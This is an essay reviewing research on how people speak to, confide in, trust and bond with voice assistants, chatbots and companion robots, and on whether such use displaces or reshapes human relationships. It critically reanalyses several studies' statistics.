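Many people change the way they speak to make themselves understood when they talk to machines. *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* (Cohn, Barreda and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which adults spoke more loudly and slowly to voice assistants, a robot and a computer avatar than to people. People make much the same changes when they talk over background noise.

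Reeves and Nass argued that people automatically treat machines as they treat each other. If so, people should speak to both in the same way. If they have instead learned separate scripts for machines, their speech should differ consistently. Cohn and colleagues tested these predictions by having 117 adults and children aged 7 to 12 say sentences to an Amazon Echo and to a human experimenter who followed the same script. Each responded to about one sentence in six as if it had been misheard.

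Both age groups took longer over their sentences and raised their pitch when they spoke to the Echo. The children raised their pitch more than the adults did, especially after the Echo misheard them. That fits their experience, since a voice assistant in one earlier study answered only half of young children's questions correctly. The results support the idea of separate scripts.

These adjustments reveal little about how much of a mind people see in the device. Participants varied in how much Alexa, the Echo's assistant, seemed like a real person to them, but their answers had no overall relation to the speed or pitch of their speech. They seem to have been adjusting to how well they expected the device to hear them, which a user could do even if she believed the device was conscious.

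The habit of speaking slowly to devices could matter in medicine, because slow speech is also a possible sign of cognitive impairment. Cohn, Weakley and Lanzi (2025), in *Speech rate as a biomarker of cognitive impairment in technology‐directed tasks*, note that most research on this sign used speech addressed to people. A program that compared recordings of people talking to Alexa with norms from that research could mistake careful speech for a symptom.

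People also word their messages differently when they write to AI. *Mind the Gap* (2025) used a language model to score messages to language-model assistants and messages to people. Those to assistants were shorter, blunter and grammatically simpler, but no less informative or emotional. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) similarly describes earlier research in which users reserved indirect, softened requests for other people.

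*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) reports that, in a large collection of ChatGPT transcripts, users shifted their style towards the model's about as much as people shift towards each other. This is compatible with the apparently conflicting evidence above, because someone can begin more bluntly with a machine and still drift towards its style as the conversation goes on. ChatGPT shifted towards its users far more than a person would, so part of what feels like rapport with a chatbot may be the chatbot copying the user's own style.

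### Taking turns

Spoken conversation depends on timing in a way that typed chat does not. In *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (Scheinberg, Kahsay and colleagues, 2026), 78 university students of German described pictures of a haunted house to a partner who had a slightly different version, and had to find the differences. Each student did this once with a classmate and once with a live speech model from OpenAI.

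| Average per student | With a classmate | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the conversation | 764 seconds | 608 seconds |
| Student's turns | 66.5 | 22.2 |
| Student's words per turn | 12.1 | 18.0 |
| Delay before the student replied | 0.32 seconds | 0.61 seconds |
| Share of the session the student spent speaking | 48% | 37% |
| Share of the student's turns spent pausing | 15% | 12% |

Students seem to have said roughly 800 words to a classmate and 400 to the AI, based on multiplying their turns by their words per turn. Scheinberg and colleagues compare the AI conversations to a supported monologue, in which each side speaks at length and then waits. They had told the model to keep to one or two sentences and leave the students time to respond, but it still took up more of the conversation than a classmate did.

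The AI may not have caused all of these differences. Classmates could see each other, in person or on a video call, while the AI was only a voice. It also worked from written descriptions of the pictures, because it made too many mistakes with the images themselves.

The students' greater fluency with the AI may partly be due to how the software handled pauses. The system assumed a student had finished after 0.2 seconds of silence, while the researchers counted only pauses of at least 0.3 seconds within a turn. If the AI started talking during a longer pause, that pause became a gap between turns, so the researchers did not count it.

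The students also reused more of the AI's grammar than their classmate's. When the researchers compared equal amounts of recent input, students reused an average of 5.2 of the AI's grammatical patterns, such as the right case after a preposition, and 3.2 of their classmate's. The AI spoke in complete, regular sentences, which may be easier to copy than a fellow learner's false starts. The students reused these patterns within minutes of hearing them, and the study did not test whether they kept using them later.

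In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain that earlier voice systems interrupted people because a small program called a turn detector had to guess when the user had finished speaking. If it guessed too early, the system cut the user off, and if it guessed too late, the reply felt sluggish. Such a detector would tend to misjudge a user who pauses to find the right words for a quarrel with her sister.

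GPT-Live, which listens and speaks at the same time, has no such detector in its audio path. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) says the model decides many times a second whether to speak, wait or interrupt. In the company's tests, people strongly preferred it to the previous voice mode in conversations of five to ten minutes. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* reports a gain of 30 percentage points over an earlier speech model on Full Duplex Bench, a test of two-way speech. The German students used an even older model, so some of the differences in the table may already have shrunk.

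GPT-Live can also say "mhmm" while the user talks. It passes harder questions to a separate model and keeps the conversation going until the answer comes back, so the advice may come from a different model than the one that said "mhmm".

It is also unclear how much such systems use a speaker's tone. Liberman (2026), in *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay*, discusses "Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen", a paper that tested how four live voice systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba handle vocal delivery as well as words. If a system ignores delivery, a user who says in a shaking voice that she is fine about her sister will get an answer that suits the words. The test came out two weeks before GPT-Live, so it doesn't show how the newer model would respond.

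### Two weeks of confiding

In *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, Kian, Zong and colleagues (2025) followed 26 university students who did daily cognitive behavioural therapy exercises at home. This therapy teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Fourteen students used Blossom, a small robot with a crocheted cover, and 12 used a chatbot. The robot and the chatbot used the same language model, GPT-3.5. The exercises were compulsory for eight days and optional for the next seven.

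Trained annotators recorded whether each message from a student revealed opinions, judgements or emotions in a highly intimate way, whether it revealed intimate facts, and whether the student was actively engaged in the exercise.

| Average share of messages | Robot, first day | Robot, last day | Chatbot, first day | Chatbot, last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly intimate opinions, judgements or emotions | 27% | 42% | 20% | 12% |
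| Actively engaged | 84% | 90% | 79% | 69% |

Intimacy and engagement both rose with the robot and fell with the chatbot, and the difference between the trends was statistically significant (p = 0.01 for intimacy and 0.03 for engagement). There was no significant difference in disclosure of facts. If a student sent 12 messages per session, the number of intimate ones would rise from about three to five with the robot and fall from two or three to one or two with the chatbot.

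The study had only 26 people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Intimacy rose by 15 percentage points in one group and fell by 8 in the other, a gap of 23 points. A rough calculation from the published statistics gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 41 points. The comparison also uses only the first and last days, so it depends heavily on what happened to each student on those days. The study took place in the stressful last two weeks of a semester.

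The students came from a larger trial, which Kian, Zong and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM-Powered Socially Assistive Robot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*. Two differences between the groups make the result harder to attribute to the robot's body. Everyone typed their answers, partly because speech recognition worked poorly with students' accents and partly so that nobody could overhear them, but only the robot spoke, so either its voice or its physical presence could have mattered. The robot group was also more anxious at the start, averaging 66.4 on an anxiety questionnaire against 46.8 for the chatbot group (p = 0.025), and may therefore have had more to confide.

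Students also did not return to the robot more often than to the chatbot. On the seven days when use was optional, they used the robot on 2.1 days on average and the chatbot on 3.7, but the difference was not significant. The amount they wrote did not differ significantly either.

In the larger trial, another 12 students filled in ordinary worksheets, and their general distress fell the most over the two weeks (d = 1.22). Distress also fell significantly in the robot group (d = 0.60), but not in the chatbot group, which had reported somewhat less distress to begin with. The worksheets involved no listener, so more intimate disclosure to a machine is not a reliable sign that it helps more.

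The interviews suggest that the robot gave some students more of a sense of company. One called it "like a friend or a pet". A student who used the chatbot said of the early conversations, "It felt like a person", but also said, "There is nobody there. It's just a bot." The student may have changed their mind, or may have felt that the chatbot was like a person without ever believing it was one.

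People might find it easier to confide in a machine when they see less of a mind in it, because a thing without opinions can't disapprove of them. Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Agent‐Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, combined 1,191 effect sizes from research on customer service. Customers generally judged automated agents less favourably than human ones, but did not see them as less competent for tasks that could hurt a customer's self-esteem. The machines' disadvantage mostly grew when other people were watching. This suggests that the user might tell the robot on her kitchen table more when she is alone with it than when she has guests. She might also find it harder to confide in a robot that seems to watch and judge her, as Pepper did for some of Kim, Lee and Mutlu's participants.

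### Trusting the answer

People can confide in a machine without believing what it tells them. In *Trust by Interface*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared how much people trusted health information from GPT-4 when it came through a chat page, an Amazon Echo Dot or a homemade robot with a speaker inside. Each participant looked up answers to nine questions, such as what causes memory loss, using each interface for three of them. The paper reports 16 participants, though some of its statistics and participant numbers suggest 20.

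People trusted the information more when they read it than when the robot spoke it (p = 0.024). Text and the Echo did not differ significantly (p = 0.628), and neither did the Echo and the robot (p = 0.122). The one significant result would not remain significant after a common correction for three comparisons, which requires p to be below about 0.017.

In interviews, participants gave plausible reasons for preferring text, few of which concerned the machine's mind. They were used to looking up health information in writing. They could reread an answer, compare it with an earlier one and show it to someone else, but they forgot parts of what they heard. The robot also didn't move, so a livelier one might have done better. Written words may help even when the system has a face. In *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups* (2025), users of a hospital avatar rated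 how much parts of its display contributed to their trust. The text of the answer scored highest, at 4.42, and the avatar's nurse's uniform lowest, at 3.43.

In another experiment, Tessitore and colleagues had people use ChatGPT by text or speech for tasks based on stories, then answer nine questions about trust. The speech group reported more general trust in technological systems (p = 0.019, d = 0.59), but the groups did not differ significantly in how truthful, accurate, useful or easy to use they found ChatGPT.

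One significant answer out of nine is weak evidence. If speech had no effect and the questions were independent, the probability of at least one significant difference would be:

1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.37

Answers to related questions tend to be correlated, so the true figure would be somewhat lower. The question that did show a difference was also about technology in general, but a user deciding whether to follow advice about her sister needs to know whether that advice is good.

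The two experiments therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest, because neither found a reliable difference between text and ordinary speech in how much people believed what the system told them, though both could easily have missed a small one. The much larger study of the travel assistant Otto also found no significant effect of voice or body on trust.

People can also trust a device with their information, which is different from believing its answers. KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (2026) describes a survey of 277 voice assistant users. Those who found their assistant more humanlike tended to enjoy it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Humanlike qualities had no direct link with perceived risk once the analysis accounted for enjoyment.

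Andrew Chen, one of the researchers, suggests that users judge the technology by how it makes them feel because they can't inspect it. Feelings would be a poor guide, since users can't tell from a pleasant voice where a company stores its recordings. But a survey taken at one time can't show that the voice changed how users felt about security. People who were never worried about security may relax, enjoy the assistant more and describe it in more human terms. An experiment that gave the same assistant different voices and asked users for personal details could separate these explanations.

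### Thinking, feeling and taking advice

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, measured whether people who saw more of a mind in a system were more likely to follow its advice, which none of the preceding studies did. They preregistered the experiment, recording their plans in advance. The 410 participants rated a language model's capacity for consciousness and other mental states. They then made a series of decisions and could revise each one after seeing advice from a language model.

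Ratings of intelligence, which covered capacities such as reasoning and planning, were strongly correlated with taking the advice, while ratings of experience were negatively related to it. The researchers found strong evidence against a positive correlation between ratings of consciousness and taking the advice, using Bayesian statistics, which can show support for the absence of an effect.

The result makes sense if people treat advice as a product of thinking. They would then have a reason to follow a model they believe reasons well, though they might expect any feelings it has to cloud its judgement. But the researchers measured these attributions and did not manipulate them, so people who already relied on language models may have rated them as more intelligent for that reason. The task also involved set decisions, and the feelings people attribute to a model might matter more when the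 advice is about a sister than about a problem with a right answer.

Miederer and colleagues reach a related conclusion about customer service. In their combined data, a model in which customers form impressions of a machine's humanlikeness, warmth and competence side by side fitted better than the one many marketing researchers had assumed, in which a machine must seem humanlike before customers find it warm or competent. A plain system could therefore seem competent without a human voice or face, although correlations between impressions can't firmly establish which comes first.

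More perceived mind does not generally mean more reliance. Colombatto and colleagues' result suggests that a voice would increase reliance if it made a system seem more intelligent, but might reduce it if it mainly made the system seem to feel. In Schroeder's experiments with human speakers, voice affected perceived thinking more than perceived feeling, which would tend to increase reliance. The effect could still be very small. In the large experiment with scripted answers, a voice raised general humanlikeness by 0.17 standard deviations. If it raised perceived intelligence by the same amount, and each standard deviation of perceived intelligence raised advice-taking by half a standard deviation, the voice would raise advice-taking by only 0.085 standard deviations.

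A humanlike manner can also lead people to rely more on a machine without changing what they think of its mind, as may have happened with the truck drivers.

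## Does talking with an AI reduce or support contact with other people?

A user who asks an assistant every evening about her sister's silence may stop calling the friend she used to ask. Researchers call it displacement when time with an AI replaces time with people. But the conversations might also calm her enough to write to her sister.

*Chatbots as Social Companions* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2023) describes how talking with an AI might reduce or support contact with other people. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in 2010 that people have limited time, so hours spent on artificial relationships leave fewer for human ones. Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to technology, warned in 2007 against using technology to solve problems such as a lack of social connection. Others worry that people who rarely talk to anyone except a machine will lose confidence and skill with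 people.

Those who expect chatbots to support social life point out that people already get comfort from pets, diaries and therapy dolls. They argue that a chatbot gives a nervous person a safe place to practise conversation, that someone with few friends has little human company to lose, and that relief from loneliness is worth having even if it never leads to more contact with people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that users of AI companions report feeling heard, a feeling people usually get only from one another.

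Both sides could be right about different users, because the effect on contact depends largely on what the AI replaces. An hour with an assistant reduces a user's contact with other people if she would otherwise have called a friend, but not if she would have watched videos alone. Loneliness and contact can also change separately, since a person may feel less lonely while seeing fewer people.

### A month of typing or talking to ChatGPT

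Most trials on this question used only typed chat. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared typing with talking. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, asked American adults to use ChatGPT (then running GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and analysed data from 981 of them. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice.

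People used the text version for an average of 4.35 minutes a day, the neutral voice for 5.56 and the engaging voice for 6.16. Some of the gap between text and voice may come from the measurement, because the researchers had to estimate typing time.

The table shows how the voice groups differed from the text group at the end, after adjusting for daily use, starting scores, topic, age and gender. The last column shows how scores differed between people whose daily use was one standard deviation apart.

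| Outcome and scale | Average at first measurement | Neutral voice compared with text | Engaging voice compared with text | One standard deviation more daily use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | 2.22 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people (0–5) | 3.23 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1–5) | 1.45 | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.11 |
| Problematic use of the chatbot (1–5) | 1.20 | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

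At equal use, people in both voice groups were less lonely, less dependent on the chatbot and less prone to compulsive use than those who typed. Fang and colleagues report that these differences were statistically significant, but the differences in socialising were not. The effects are tiny. The loneliness score averages eight questions, so moving one answer by one step, such as from "often" to "sometimes", changes the score by 0.125. A difference of 0.04 is equivalent to about one person in three making one such change and nobody else changing.

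Fang and colleagues also found that the advantages of voice faded with heavier use, mainly for the neutral voice. Their model gives this difference in socialising between the neutral voice and text:

difference = 0.008 − 0.055 × z

z is the number of standard deviations by which a person's daily use exceeds the average. At average use, the two groups score almost the same. At two standard deviations above average, people with the neutral voice score about 0.10 lower than the other group on a scale from 0 to 5. The scale averages six questions about how many relatives and friends a person sees or can rely on, so moving one answer by one step would change the score by more than 0.10. The neutral voice's advantage on problematic use also disappeared at about one standard deviation above average use. The engaging voice's advantages did not shrink significantly with heavier use.

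Even these small differences are less certain than they look. When researchers compare two groups of n people, the standard error (roughly, how far chance typically throws off the estimate) is about:

standard error ≈ s × √(2 ÷ n)

Here s is the spread of scores that the model leaves unexplained, which was 0.396 for loneliness. With 327 people in each group, the standard error would be about 0.031, and a difference of 0.04 would not be significant. The published standard error is 0.014, which the formula gives for 1,635 people per group, five times as many. Fang and colleagues seem to have treated each person's five weekly answers as if they came from five different people.

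They also ran an analysis that allowed for repeated answers from the same person, in which each voice lowered loneliness by 0.02, with a standard error of 0.02, and neither had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. Hamada and Gu accordingly describe the four-week trial of text and two voice modes as finding no significant effect on loneliness or socialising. With larger standard errors, the difference in socialising among heavy users would also not be significant.

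The links with daily use have a different weakness, because participants chose how long to talk. A woman whose closest friend moves away in the second week may become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, without either change causing the other. Adjusting for her initial loneliness doesn't remove this problem. Adjusting for use also weakens the comparison between voice and text, because voice seems to have led people to talk for longer, so those who type for ten minutes a day may differ from those who speak for the same time.

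The trial also cannot show whether ChatGPT made people more or less lonely, because every participant used it. Across all groups, loneliness and socialising each fell by about 0.02 points a week, or 0.08 over the month. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain these declines.

The two voices also differed in what ChatGPT said. With the engaging voice, it had instructions to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and to express feelings openly. With the neutral voice, it had instructions to be formal and efficient. The text group used ChatGPT with its usual manner. An automated classifier labelled 47% of the text replies empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. So if heavy users of the neutral voice did socialise less, the reason could be its less empathetic replies rather than its sound.

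Finally, the analysis left out about six in ten of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The researchers excluded people who missed three days in a row, sent too few messages or didn't keep to their assigned mode. If people who disliked talking aloud to a phone dropped out of the voice groups, those who stayed would not be comparable to the people who typed.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), another paper from the trial, concludes that receiving emotional support from an AI shifts people's preferences even if they didn't choose it. The researchers asked participants separately whether they would turn to an AI and whether they would turn to a person. This is sensible because someone can become more willing to ask an AI without becoming less willing to ask friends.

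### Two weeks without AI

An experiment can test displacement more directly by taking AI away from people who already use it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States to stop using AI for either two weeks or one day, chosen at random. Giving up AI left people less lonely and in more contact with others.

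This is the best evidence for displacement so far, partly because few participants were using AI for company. About a fifth had never used it socially, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The likely losses are therefore small everyday exchanges, such as asking a colleague how to fix a spreadsheet or a neighbour how to prune a rose. Bryson's argument was about artificial relationships, but AI can also displace contact when people don't regard it as a friend.

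People who give up AI for two weeks know it, and some may guess what the researchers expect. The comparison group gave it up for a day, so both groups got a similar request, which reduces that problem but doesn't remove it. The participants had also already built AI into their routines, so someone who starts using an assistant may not lose as much contact as these participants regained. The experiment did not separate typing from talking.

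Studies of companion apps are harder to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts less interaction with people and, through that, lower well-being. This pattern would appear if AI companions displaced contact with people, but also if people took up a companion because their social lives were already shrinking.

### A stranger, a chatbot or a journal

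If an AI replaces a conversation with a person, it matters whether it provides the same benefits. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how psychologists there tested this with 296 students in their first semester, when many are far from old friends and haven't yet made new ones. The psychologists randomly assigned each student to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting another first-year student they didn't know, texting a chatbot called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. The psychologists had designed Sam to be an ideal friend who listened, checked in and took feelings seriously.

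Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a person, and by about 2% both among those who texted a chatbot named Sam and among those who kept a journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after writing in a journal, but their loneliness didn't fall any further.

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of sympathetic words can't explain the result. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that students missed the chance to give support as well as receive it. They showed much less empathy to Sam than to a fellow student, perhaps because they didn't think Sam needed any. In the psychologist Nicholas Epley's three-factor theory, lonely people have more reason to see a mind in a machine, but he doubts that a machine can satisfy them. He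 told Fortune (2026) that a chatbot doesn't give people the sense "of being known by another person".

There are more mundane explanations. Petrova (2026) points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the pairs of students met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting. A fellow student can also suggest lunch or a study group, and a third of the students in pairs exchanged contact details at the end. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. If it didn't, it would have been a poor friend.

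That paper also describes a more favourable result, in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a stranger. The findings may differ partly because of when people were questioned. Someone who has just had a pleasant chat may feel less alone for an hour but no different two weeks later.

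Loneliness did not rise among the students who used a chatbot in the UBC experiment, so the experiment doesn't support the stronger claim that chatbots make people lonely. The results suggest that people lose something when a chatbot replaces another person, but little when it replaces a journal. Most of the students were only mildly lonely to begin with and had many potential friends around them. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks AI companions could still be valuable to more isolated people, such as elderly adults.

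### Whether it helps to see a mind in a companion

Many users of companion apps say the apps have improved their social lives. In early 2023, Guingrich and Graziano surveyed 82 regular users of Replika and 135 people who didn't use it. On a scale from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful), users gave Replika an average of 5.16 for its effect on their social interactions and 4.84 for its effect on their relationships with family and friends. Non-users, who had to imagine having a Replika, gave averages of 3.86 and 3.80.

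Users who thought their Replika was more conscious also reported more social benefit (a correlation of 0.44). Guingrich and Graziano suggest that people may benefit more from a companion they see as humanlike, or that people with greater social needs may both see more of a mind in it and benefit more from it. One user in their study said her Replika had made her "a better communicator".

The survey can't establish that seeing a mind in Replika helped anyone. The researchers recruited users through a Reddit forum for Replika enthusiasts, so people who had a bad experience and deleted the app were unlikely to take part. Non-users who thought Replika was more conscious also expected more benefit from it (a correlation of 0.28). At least some of the same link among users could therefore come from a generally favourable attitude to chatbots.

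The same researchers then ran a randomised trial, reported in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025). People either typed to Replika or played word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Of the 183 people who began, 155 finished. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in satisfaction with their social lives or in how they thought the daily task had affected their relationships. With about 78 people in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was at least about 0.45 standard deviations, so it could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

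The trial gives little sign that Replika reduced people's desire for company. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who used it reported a greater wish for company, support or someone to talk to after one week (1.95 against 1.46) and after two (1.94 against 1.49), though not after three. Perhaps talking to Replika reminded them of what they enjoyed about talking to people. But people can also want company more when they lack it, so the scores could mean that Replika left a need unmet.

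People who saw Replika as more humanlike said that it had done more for their social lives, with a correlation of 0.71 by the last day. But the researchers found no significant link when they measured social health with a standard questionnaire. People who credited the word games with more humanlike qualities also said the games had affected their social lives more, though this link was weaker. So people who see a mind in a companion tend to believe it has changed their relationships, but this trial provides no evidence that those relationships changed. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, too, how conscious people thought ChatGPT was had no significant link with how lonely they were at the end or how much they socialised.

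Loneliness at the start did not predict how humanlike people found Replika (a correlation of 0.03), but wanting company did (0.40). This result fits Epley's theory if his "sociality motivation" means actively wanting contact, since a person can be lonely for years and stop looking for company.

### Growing attached without growing less lonely

Designers can make a chatbot friendlier without giving it a voice or a body. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested how this affects people over a month. They adjusted the language model Llama 3.1 with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its replies in a chosen direction. The five settings ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. At the warm end, the model's replies included jokes,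 claims about its own feelings and experiences, and expressions of interest in getting closer to the user.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly varied whether people discussed their emotional lives or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. They did not vary whether people typed or spoke. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again roughly a month later.

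On scales from 0 to 100, people with the warmer versions felt 10.3 points more understood than people with the colder ones, and each week they felt 6.0 points sadder that the conversations were over. They also became keener to seek AI companionship in future. But they came to enjoy the warmth less. They found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than others found the colder ones in the first session, and 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Moderate warmth had the strongest effects, and the most effusive version put some people off.

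The warmer versions did not noticeably improve people's social lives. A combined score for loneliness and social connection was only 0.04 standard deviations higher with them than with the colder versions (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10). The narrow interval is good evidence that any effect of warmth on social health over a month was very small. It is weaker evidence about the effect of AI itself, since the people with colder versions also talked to an AI every day.

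The result also suggests that seeing a mind in a chatbot may not be enough to improve people's relationships. After a month, people who used the warmer versions rated AI assistants 11.0 points higher on how conscious they seem, and 4.9 points higher on whether they really are conscious and can feel things. Yet Kirk and colleagues found no clear benefit to social health, even with far more participants than the Replika trial. Four weeks may be too short for such a benefit to appear.

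The researchers classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because these people came to want the AI more while liking it less. But they sorted everyone into four groups according to whether wanting and liking rose or fell, so about a quarter of people would have landed in this group even if both had changed at random. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who got a warmer version of the AI instead of a colder one, about one additional person showed this pattern.

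Whether any of this counts as attachment depends on the definition. In psychology, an attachment figure is someone a person wants to stay close to, turns to in distress, relies on as a secure base for exploring the world, and misses when they are apart. Kirk and colleagues' main measure, sadness when the week's conversations ended, covers only missing someone. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The review concluded that people form bonds that matter to them, but that the studies hadn't shown true attachment or a distinct addiction. Someone may turn to a chatbot for comfort most evenings and still stop using it without much trouble. In the Replika trial, only 22% of those who answered a later survey had kept using the chatbot after the study, whereas 62% had kept playing the word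 games.

### Companion robots and older people

Studies in care homes involve much lonelier people and machines that have bodies. Robinson, MacDonald and colleagues (2013), in *The Psychosocial Effects of a Companion Robot*, randomly assigned 40 residents of a care facility in Auckland to the usual activities or to sessions with Paro, a furry robot seal. The sessions lasted an hour and took place twice a week for 12 weeks. Loneliness fell significantly in the Paro group compared with the other group.

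Paro moves and makes seal-like sounds when people stroke or talk to it, but it doesn't speak, so the residents could not have been responding to advice or sympathetic words. They met Paro in groups, and more of them joined in conversations about it than about the facility's own dog. A robot in a shared room can give people something to talk about with each other, which an assistant on a private phone rarely does. This supports the idea that machines can encourage human contact. However, the residents' conversations with one another could have caused the fall in loneliness, so it is hard to credit to the robot alone.

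*Animal-Assisted Therapy and Loneliness in Nursing Homes* (Banks, Willoughby and Banks, 2008) compared visits from a living dog, visits from Sony's robot dog AIBO and no visits. Residents who had either kind of visit became less lonely than those who had none. They grew attached to both dogs, but this did not seem to explain why they became less lonely. As with Paro, the robot may have helped partly by bringing people together or relieving boredom.

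Both studies were small, and neither compared the robot with the same character on a screen or with extra visits from a person. A care home choosing between a robot and more visits would most need the second comparison. The robots were also far simpler than a talking companion that runs a language model. An older woman living alone with such a companion might talk to it instead of calling her daughter, or she might call more often because she wants to share what it said.

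## Do habits formed with machines carry over to people?

Someone who talks with an AI every day may see her friends and family as often as before but treat them differently. Suppose the user with the silent sister gets used to cutting her assistant off once she has heard enough. If that habit makes her interrupt her sister too, it has carried over. She might also learn patience from an assistant that always answers calmly. Most experiments measure only how people treat the machine, so there is much less evidence on carry-over than on perceived mind.

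### The schema account

Guingrich and Graziano (2024), in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, use schemas to explain carry-over. Schemas are the mental models people use to work out what they are dealing with and how to behave towards it. An assistant that talks like a person leads the user, perhaps without her noticing, to treat it as conscious, which activates her schema for conscious beings. While that schema is active, she practises a behaviour, such as snapping at the assistant when it misunderstands her. It never snaps back, so she does it again. Because she uses the same schema for her sister, the practice makes her more likely to snap at her sister too.

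None of these steps requires the assistant to be conscious. A pilot can likewise pick up a bad habit in a flight simulator without flying a real plane. Guingrich and Graziano therefore take no position on whether AI is conscious, and argue that whether people perceive it as conscious matters more.

If a body makes people see more of a mind in a machine, the account also implies that robots should produce more carry-over than typed chat. Guingrich and Graziano cite an experiment in which 134 German speakers learned about either the text chatbot Cleverbot or a humanoid robot with a woman's face. Participants attributed more mind to the robot, even when it was described as running on a simple algorithm. But the experiment didn't measure how they then treated other people.

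To test the whole chain, researchers could give everyone the same AI, persuade half of them that it might be conscious, and have half of each group practise being rude to it and the other half polite. They would then measure how rude each person was to a stranger:

effect of perceived consciousness = (R₁ − P₁) − (R₀ − P₀)

R₁ and P₁ are the average rudeness of people who practised rudeness and politeness, respectively, among those who thought the AI might be conscious. R₀ and P₀ are the same averages for everyone else. If R₁ were 3.0, P₁ 2.4, R₀ 2.7 and P₀ 2.5, the effect would be (3.0 − 2.4) − (2.7 − 2.5) = 0.4. A precise estimate close to zero would count heavily against the view that carry-over depends on thinking the AI might be conscious. If both differences were 0.2, for example, rudeness would carry over as a habit whatever people thought of the machine.

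Defenders could still say that the schema was active without people knowing it. Guingrich and Graziano describe a survey of 469 people in which answers to indirect questions about an AI's mind did not correlate with answers to direct ones. Researchers would therefore have to choose their measure of perceived consciousness in advance.

### Cruelty, catharsis and games

Long before AI, people worried that habits formed with nonhumans would carry over to humans. Immanuel Kant thought that people owed nothing to animals directly, but that a man who is cruel to animals becomes hard in his dealings with people. Kate Darling, who studies the ethics of robots, has extended the argument to lifelike robots. On this view, society might have reason to protect robots from abuse even though they feel nothing, because abusing them hardens people towards each other.

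This argument doesn't require people to see machines as conscious. Kicking a robot dog might dull someone's reaction to anything that yelps, even if they are sure the robot feels nothing. The argument is hard to test by observing who kicks robots, since a cruel person may mistreat both robots and people without either habit causing the other.

Others object that people keep their behavior in different settings separate. Someone can shoot hundreds of characters in a video game and then make dinner for her children, and a ruthless chess player may be a generous friend. People also act differently depending on whom they are with. In *Cues trigger depiction schemas for robots, as they do for human identities*, Doyle and Hodges (2023) argue that people switch between schemas with robots much as they do with other people. If a user has one schema for her assistant and another for her sister, practice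 with the assistant need not affect how she treats her sister.

Unlike conversation with an assistant, though, a game has a clear beginning, end and set of rules. A user might talk to the assistant about a quarrel in the same kitchen where she talks about it with her family. So the objection is probably stronger for a robot in an arcade than for an assistant at home.

Some designers hope that people will be kinder if they can take their anger out on machines. One of them, Luria, built a cushion that shakes harder as people stick more sharp tools into it, and has suggested a humanlike robot bust that reacts to thrown knives. Guingrich and Graziano call this "relief", as opposed to "practice", and doubt that it works. Research suggests that venting anger doesn't reduce later aggression and can increase it. But few of those experiments involved anything that talked, so they are only indirect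 evidence about insulting a chatbot.

Even so, Guingrich and Graziano don't want to regulate how people treat AI, because they think no politician could get such a law passed. They would rather companies built AI that doesn't reward abuse. For example, in 2010 Apple's assistant Siri answered a sexist insult with "I'd blush if I could", and Apple later changed the answer to "I will not respond to that". Guingrich and Graziano also suggest an agency, modelled on the one that approves drugs in the United States, to test how new systems affect users' behaviour.

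### What children pick up from voice assistants

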